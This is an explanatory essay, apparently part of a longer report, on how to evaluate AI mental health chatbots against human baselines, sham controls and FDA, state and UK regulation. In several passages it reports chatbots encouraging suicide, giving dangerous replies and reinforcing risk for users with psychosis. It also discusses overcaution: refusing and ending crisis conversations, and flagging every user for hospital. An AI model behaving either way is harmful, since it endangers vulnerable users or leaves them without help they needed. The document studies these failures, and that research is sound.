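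These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. To begin to find out whether it did, we would need to know how common the same signs are in a typical week among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. If 0.15% of them were also planning suicide, OpenAI's figure would be what we'd expect from a chatbot with no effect. Dividing a yearly survey figure by 52 wouldn't give the weekly rate, because someone who plans suicide for months would count in many weeks.

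Even if the rate of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations matched the rate in the general population, that wouldn't show whether ChatGPT is safe. People in distress may be more likely to use ChatGPT, just as they are more likely to call a crisis line. Many people who are planning suicide also never mention it to ChatGPT, which would lower the measured rate.

False alarms can also inflate the reported rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 of every million users reveal a suicidal plan. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 real cases and 999 false ones. The company would report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.10%.

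Deaths among users need a baseline for the same reason. At an assumed suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 1,700 of 900 million users would die by suicide every week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. Dangerous replies in a transcript matter a great deal, but a list of such deaths can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate.

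### Is "no worse than a human" good enough?

When the FDA's advisers discussed who should be responsible for harm from AI mental health tools, Nicholas Jacobson, senior author on the Therabot study, warned them not to expect perfection. According to the FDA's summary, he compared the tools with self-driving cars, where human performance is the benchmark. If self-driving cars crash half as often as human drivers, keeping them off the road until they never crash will lead to more deaths. Therapists also miss warning signs, so an AI that misses fewer could save lives even if it still misses some.

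The comparison is harder to apply to conversations than to cars. Researchers can count crashes per mile for human drivers, but there is no good estimate of how often a therapist, a friend or a crisis line does serious harm per conversation. A self-driving car also usually replaces a human driver, whereas an AI often takes part in conversations that would otherwise not have happened. If the AI harms someone who would otherwise have gone to sleep and felt better in the morning, the fact that a therapist might have made the same mistake doesn't show that the AI was safe.

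#### Repeated failures

Even if an AI fails as often as therapists do, it may fail different people. Therapists differ in the mistakes they make, so a patient whose therapist misjudges them can try another. Millions of people use the same AI model, and it may fail in much the same way each time a certain kind of user talks to it. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. A model could match therapists on average and still be much worse than them for people with psychosis.

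The total number of failures is a weaker objection, though a common one. If an AI mishandled conversations with one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million people who might show signs of suicidal planning in a week, it would fail 1,350 people, but human helpers who had the same conversations and failed at the same rate would fail just as many. Sharing one model also has an advantage, because a company can correct a mistake for everyone at once, and nobody can retrain every therapist that quickly. But an update can make replies worse for everyone just as fast, as the regressions in Anthropic's card suggest.

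#### Long conversations

A therapy session usually ends after about an hour, but a conversation with an AI can go on for days. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is:

- 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1% over 10 replies
- 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% over 200 replies

The risk rises this much even if the model's safeguards never weaken, and they may well weaken. When OpenAI tested long conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the October model's safety held up better than its predecessor's. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The conversations in the test of nine chatbots had at most 10 turns, so that test can't show what happens after 200 turns.

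#### Duty of care

A therapist who learns that a patient plans suicide has a professional duty to act, which may mean calling someone. AI companies have taken on much less. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer imminent threats of serious violence against others to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since let parents receive safety notifications, and announced in February 2026 that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact. Human review is also hard at this scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with millions of messages.

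The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, shows why this matters and why it is difficult. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Any of them could have raised the alarm had they known, but some people tell an AI precisely because they expect it to tell nobody. If assistants alerted someone more often, they might save some users but lead others to say nothing at all.

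Jacobson's argument is compatible with holding companies responsible, and Jacobson told the advisers that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, replied that responsibility usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Even if an AI made only as many mistakes as a therapist, its users would therefore have less protection than the therapist's patients when something went wrong.

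Lawsuits are relevant to this standard because a court looks at one person's case, not at an average. A negligence claim usually depends on whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure contributed to the harm. Evidence that the product helps most users would settle neither question. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The number of cases does not measure how often harm occurs, because people sue only after something has gone badly wrong.

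#### The cost of refusing

An AI that refuses to discuss suicide also makes mistakes, but they are harder to see. Suppose that, among 1,000 people in crisis, an AI that keeps talking prevents five suicide attempts and provokes one. An AI that gives a crisis number and ends the conversation does neither, so four more people attempt suicide than with the first AI. A test that counts only harmful replies would still give the second AI a perfect score.

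These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why an AI with no recorded harm isn't necessarily the safest. If the AI that keeps talking provoked six attempts and prevented five, refusing would be better. Companies need to measure what happens to people after a refusal as well as after a conversation.

"No worse than a human" is a reasonable standard for mistakes that every helper makes, such as missing a vague hint. To test whether an assistant meets it, researchers would have to specify which humans they are comparing it with and give those humans the same full conversations. They would also have to report results separately for people with psychosis or suicidal plans, because a good average could hide failures with the people in most danger.

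### Limits that don't depend on human performance

Some behaviour should be off limits however often humans do it. A few crisis line responders have encouraged callers to kill themselves, but that doesn't excuse an AI that does the same. An absolute limit, such as never encouraging suicide and never telling someone at risk how to do it, requires no comparison with humans.

Such limits work best where breaking them helps nobody. Encouraging suicide has no benefit to weigh against its harm, so a ban on it takes nothing useful away from other users. The newer models in Transluce's test already come close to meeting that limit.

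Requests with more than one possible purpose are harder. A ban on encouraging suicide wouldn't stop an AI from polishing a farewell note that a user presents as fiction. A ban on all writing about suicide would stop that, but the AI would also have to turn away novelists and people writing about a death in the family. Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response isn't always clear.

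Demanding that an AI never miss a suicidal user makes even less sense. A program could meet that standard by flagging everyone as suicidal, much as GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in an earlier study. For missed warnings, a company has to report both how many real cases the AI missed and how many people it flagged needlessly, then defend the balance it chose. Human performance on the same cases would help show what is achievable.

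No test can prove that an AI assistant will never encourage suicide. To show with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than one conversation in a million, a company would need about three million test conversations without a failure. That is too many for any clinical trial. A company could simulate them, but the result would cover only the kinds of users that somebody thought to simulate.

Proving that an AI has broken an absolute limit is far easier. One authentic transcript in which it encourages a suicide is enough, without a control group, a population rate or proof that the user was harmed. The company can start correcting the model at once, while finding out whether the AI helps or harms people on average may take years.

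## What comparisons do regulators and legislators require?

In the United States, the comparison required of a chatbot depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. A chatbot offered as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and the FDA normally reviews it before it goes on sale. If the maker offers much the same chatbot as help with everyday stress, it may reach the same depressed people without review.

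### The FDA's routes to market

FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency judges a product's intended use from its design and distribution as well as from the company's own words. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with a disease isn't a device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when they feel anxious. Otherwise, the route depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market:

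| Route | Which products | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The product is as safe and effective as that device |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | The new type of device is reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The product is safe and effective, independently of any other device |
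| Low-risk device that the FDA leaves alone | For example, reminders for people recovering from addiction | Nothing before sale |
| Wellness product | Healthy living, unrelated to disease | Nothing before sale |

The device used for comparison in a 510(k) is called the predicate, which is different from a control group. A company seeking premarket approval may run a trial with a sham control, and one seeking 510(k) clearance may also need a trial, because the FDA's rules for existing computerised therapies require clinical data. But if the predicate reached the market by beating a weak control, matching it is little evidence that the new device works.

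The first generative chatbot to get through De Novo could become the predicate for the next, which could become the predicate for a third. Each could be slightly worse than the last, as in a chain of non-inferiority trials. The control group in the first chatbot's trial could therefore affect the standard for years. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these products and that the other two routes should require randomised trials.

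By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI and fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, but no mental health device that used AI. The mental health devices were mostly prescription products for use alongside ordinary care, so their trials don't show what happens when software replaces a clinician. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that still no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

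Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, argued that existing policy handles low-risk wellness products well. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go from a mild problem to a crisis quickly. Zuckerman's objection is the stronger argument for a chatbot that invites people to talk about their feelings, since a wellness label doesn't control what they bring up, though it is less persuasive for a meditation timer. The committee's chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, said the meeting was not about broadly available AI platforms, which left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

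### What the advisers wanted chatbots compared with

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its advice doesn't bind the agency. The FDA asked the committee to imagine an adult with diagnosed major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try a chatbot. In this scenario, a doctor prescribes the chatbot, and the patient uses it alone at home.

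The transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) shows that the agency was unsure what to compare a mental health chatbot with. Pamela Scott, who leads the FDA team for psychiatric devices, asked what control groups would be reasonable and what an ideal sham would look like for a chatbot.

The neurologist Ray Dorsey said that a waiting list was not an adequate control and would overstate the benefit. Evidence from psychotherapy trials supports this. The official accounts are milder. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says waiting lists "may not be ideal controls", and the later minutes record support for robust comparators beyond waiting lists. A company planning a trial could interpret the summary as allowing a waiting-list control and the minutes as warning against one.

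The psychiatrist John Torous raised the same problem with the Peterson Health Technology Institute's review of digital products, because many of the studies it covered used waiting lists or inactive controls. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, agreed the concern was valid and offered to share the results separated by type of control. The institute's finding that software helps people who get no other care may therefore be too favourable.

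Torous wanted each chatbot compared with several alternatives, including doing nothing, using a mindfulness app and talking to a chatbot about the weather. Bhatt's summary added walking, conversation with other people, and medication. Comparing a chatbot with one that talks about the weather helps to show whether the therapeutic content matters, while comparing it with walking or medication shows whether the patient should have done something else.

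For the imaginary patient, who has refused therapy, the most realistic alternative is ordinary care without therapy. A trial comparing the chatbot with that care would show whether prescribing it helps, while a trial comparing it with a sham would show whether its techniques help beyond the effects of attention and hope. The FDA usually asks the second question because people in psychiatric trials often improve a lot on placebo, but the patient's doctor may care more about whether prescribing the chatbot helps.

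The committee also wanted to know more than whether scores on a depression questionnaire fell:

- whether people function better in daily life
- how often the chatbot misses signs of danger
- whether it works for people with several conditions, whom trials often exclude
- whether users become more isolated, a harm that the psychiatrist Omer Liran said many studies don't look for

Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, asked for the "false negative rate" but described it as how often a device reports a problem that isn't there, which is the false positive rate.

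Thomas Maddox, another cardiologist, worried that with so many demands nobody would get through the approval process. He suggested that companies measure some of the more elaborate outcomes after release, in, say, 10% of cases each year. This is sensible for slow changes such as having more friends, but without a control group it would be a poor way to find out whether the chatbot works.

### How do you build a sham chatbot?

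In its paper, the FDA recommends that the sham take as much of people's time as the device, be about as easy to use, and show similar content with the therapy removed. It also recommends checking before the main trial that the blinding works.

Researchers can make a sham version of older therapy software, though it is difficult. If a program teaches CBT through fixed lessons, they can replace the lessons with facts about the brain and keep the same screens, reminders and quizzes. This is harder with a generative chatbot, which has no fixed lessons to replace. When someone types that their marriage is ending, an ordinary language model will sympathise, ask questions and perhaps suggest calling a friend, even if nobody has told it to provide therapy.

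Researchers could instruct the control chatbot to avoid all that. But if it answers a message about divorce with a remark about the weather, the person will soon guess which group they are in. They may also feel rejected, and if that makes them worse, the real chatbot will look better by comparison. If the control chatbot responds kindly instead, it may provide much of what the trial is meant to measure.

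The committee's suggestions have versions of this problem. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, proposed a chatbot that offers relaxation exercises and support, as long as that approach does little for major depression. This control would be believable, but support may be part of what makes therapy work. Dorsey proposed giving both groups a basic wellness app that tells people to exercise, see their children and use their phones less, and adding the therapy chatbot for one group. Participants might not know which version was being tested, but they would know whether they had a chatbot. Exercise can also relieve depression, so the control group might improve by following the app's advice.

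A trial also needs more people if its sham is more helpful. Suppose a chatbot would improve depression by 0.5 standard deviations compared with no treatment. The sample size can be calculated with the formula for non-inferiority trials, replacing the margin with the chatbot's advantage over the sham. If the sham has no effect, the trial needs about 63 people per group. If the sham improves depression by 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 175 per group, and if by 0.4, nearly 1,570. Companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer a sham that doesn't help participants, even if participants can tell it's a sham.

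Matching the time people spend is also hard. In the ChatMind trial, far more people finished their sessions with ChatGPT than with ChatMind. Requiring equal time would remove that difference, but it would also hide whether one program is easier to stick with, which matters in ordinary use.

To be ethical, a sham chatbot also has to respond properly when someone in the control group says they are about to kill themselves. Both groups then get the same help in a crisis, so the trial can't show whether the real chatbot's crisis response works.

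No sham control will solve all of these problems. A reasonable compromise would be a trial with two control groups, one using a friendly chatbot with no treatment plan and the other getting ordinary care. At the end, researchers would ask all participants which program they thought they had. If the therapy chatbot beat ordinary care but not the friendly chatbot, it would still be useful to patients, but its maker couldn't attribute the benefit to the therapy techniques.

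### Over the counter, without a diagnosis, and for children

The FDA then asked what would change if the company sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose people itself, or offered it to children. The committee wanted stronger evidence at each step, and sometimes a different baseline:

| Use | Evidence the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Trials against more than a waiting list, first with a clinician overseeing use |
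| Over the counter, for adults with a diagnosis | Mild depression only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or get help when risk is high |
| The same, for several conditions | A still higher bar, including better tools for telling conditions apart |
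| Prescribed to children and adolescents | Large trials in young people, involving specialists, with continuous clinical oversight |

Members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by children. They also worried about fairness if poorer patients got a chatbot while others got a clinician.

According to the FDA's summary, trials of a chatbot that works alone may also need to show that it does as well as one with human involvement. Researchers could test this non-inferiority by giving all participants the same chatbot and randomly assigning half of them to have staff monitor their conversations. The Therabot trial couldn't test it because staff monitored everyone who used the program.

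Dorsey wanted years of safety data across thousands of people and an extraordinarily favourable record. Even if none of 5,000 users were seriously harmed, 180 of 300,000 later users could still be.

Clinicians are a difficult baseline for diagnosis because they don't always agree. Goodman suggested limiting over-the-counter use to people who score below 10 on the PHQ-9, but admitted that a self-reported score might not guarantee mild depression. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, said the company should also show that the app doesn't harm people without depression, since someone else in the family could open it.

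David McMullen, who runs the FDA office responsible for these devices, told the committee that at least one mental health device already had an over-the-counter indication through 510(k).

### The FDA's turn towards the average clinician

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The FDA states on its page for the paper that the paper doesn't change policy or set out what evidence the agency will expect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many companies had expected draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away.

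The paper's main idea is to assess AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, had similarly suggested at the November meeting that oversight of chatbots be modeled on clinicians' credentials.

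Under a model the FDA has floated for regulating generative AI medical devices, the AI would have to match a benchmark that could be either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The FDA leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists, and whether to test the AI alone or together with a clinician.

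The choice between the FDA's two options could decide whether a product passes. McBain and colleagues gave three AI assistants a suicide-response test. All three did better than the median group of clinicians and trainees, but none came close to the expert panel, so they would pass under one option and fail under the other.

This approach may work better for an AI that reads scans than for one that provides therapy. If an AI finds the same tumours as a good radiologist, patients will probably benefit. It is much less certain that an AI that gives good replies will help people recover from depression.

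*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists several possible forms of clinical confirmation: tests on past patients' data, conversations with actors playing patients, ratings by clinicians, prospective studies, and shadow deployment, in which the AI runs in the background without affecting care. Shadow deployment has the same problem as the replayed peer-counselling sessions, because the patient is answering the human and not the AI. Of these, only a prospective study could show that patients got better because of the chatbot, and only if it had a control group.

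The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has proposed this trade before but been reluctant to make it. That may be changing. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting developers release medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen had warned the committee against this approach. Monitoring can catch common failures quickly, but people harmed in the meantime will have been in something like a trial without a control group.

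The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the consultation. Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which products count as devices. This omission may matter more for mental health than anything else in the paper, because a company that stays in the wellness category doesn't have to match a median clinician or anyone else.

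### State laws: a licence or a protocol

Some US states have acted without waiting for the FDA. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. These professionals may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

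The act contains no performance test, so offering a chatbot as therapy would still be illegal even if it outperformed every therapist in Illinois in a large trial. The best argument for this is accountability, since licensed therapists, unlike chatbots, have professional duties and can lose their licences. The rule is harder to defend as a judgement about quality, because a licence shows that someone completed their training, not that their patients recover. In the SUMMIT trial, supervised nurses, midwives and doulas without a mental health background did nearly as well as specialists.

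The act applies to companies that offer or advertise therapy, so it affects therapy chatbots most. People who can't use one may turn instead to a general-purpose assistant whose maker never claimed to offer therapy and never tested it in a trial. Nevada's 2025 law, which bans companies from representing that their AI can provide professional mental health care, has a similar weakness.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal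 thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

These laws set a fixed standard, with no human or untreated group for comparison. That makes them quick to apply and easy to check, and they cover products that the FDA doesn't review. But an operator can comply by giving a crisis line number to people who will never call it. California's count of referrals doesn't measure how many users the chatbot missed or how many reached a counsellor. A rising count could mean that detection improved, that more people used the product, or that more of them were suicidal.

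Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to naming a clinical baseline. It gives companies a defence against certain charges of unlicensed practice if, among other things, they have a written policy on testing. The policy must describe how they ensure the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist.

Taken literally, "no greater risk" than a therapist means a non-inferiority margin of zero. A chatbot exactly as safe as a therapist would pass such a test only 2.5% of the time, however many people took part. Companies will probably ask clinicians to compare replies instead.

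### Britain and the professional bodies

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a product can be sold as a medical device. This depends on whether the product has a medical purpose, as in the United States, and on how much its software does. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class can declare that they meet the requirements, but an outside body must check devices in higher classes. Manufacturers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, which doesn't always require a new trial comparing the device with a therapist or a sham treatment.

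The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on what to use. Its evidence standards for digital products call for a comparison with current care in Britain, because the health service needs to know whether a product improves on what it already provides. In 2023 NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, which were structured programmes rather than chatbots that write their own replies. Patients were to use them with support from a clinician while researchers gathered more evidence.

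A product that is safe enough to sell but no better than existing care can satisfy the MHRA but not NICE. In the US, insurers play some of NICE's role. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the FDA's advisers that insurers want measurable outcomes and evidence from ordinary use, and that insurers did not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools.

The American Psychological Association wants more evidence before and after a product's release. Its representative, Vaile Wright, told the FDA's committee that companies market some products for other purposes while people use them as mental health tools. Wright asked for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared, so that patients and clinicians could distinguish them from products it has chosen not to regulate. In a health advisory that month, the association warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps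 in place of a qualified professional.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association went further and said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Nicholas Jacobson had presented the Therabot trial at the same meeting, but whether it counts as high-quality evidence depends largely on whether one accepts a waiting list as the comparison. Both associations represent people whose work AI might replace, which is a reason to check their arguments, but the committee's independent members asked for much the same evidence.
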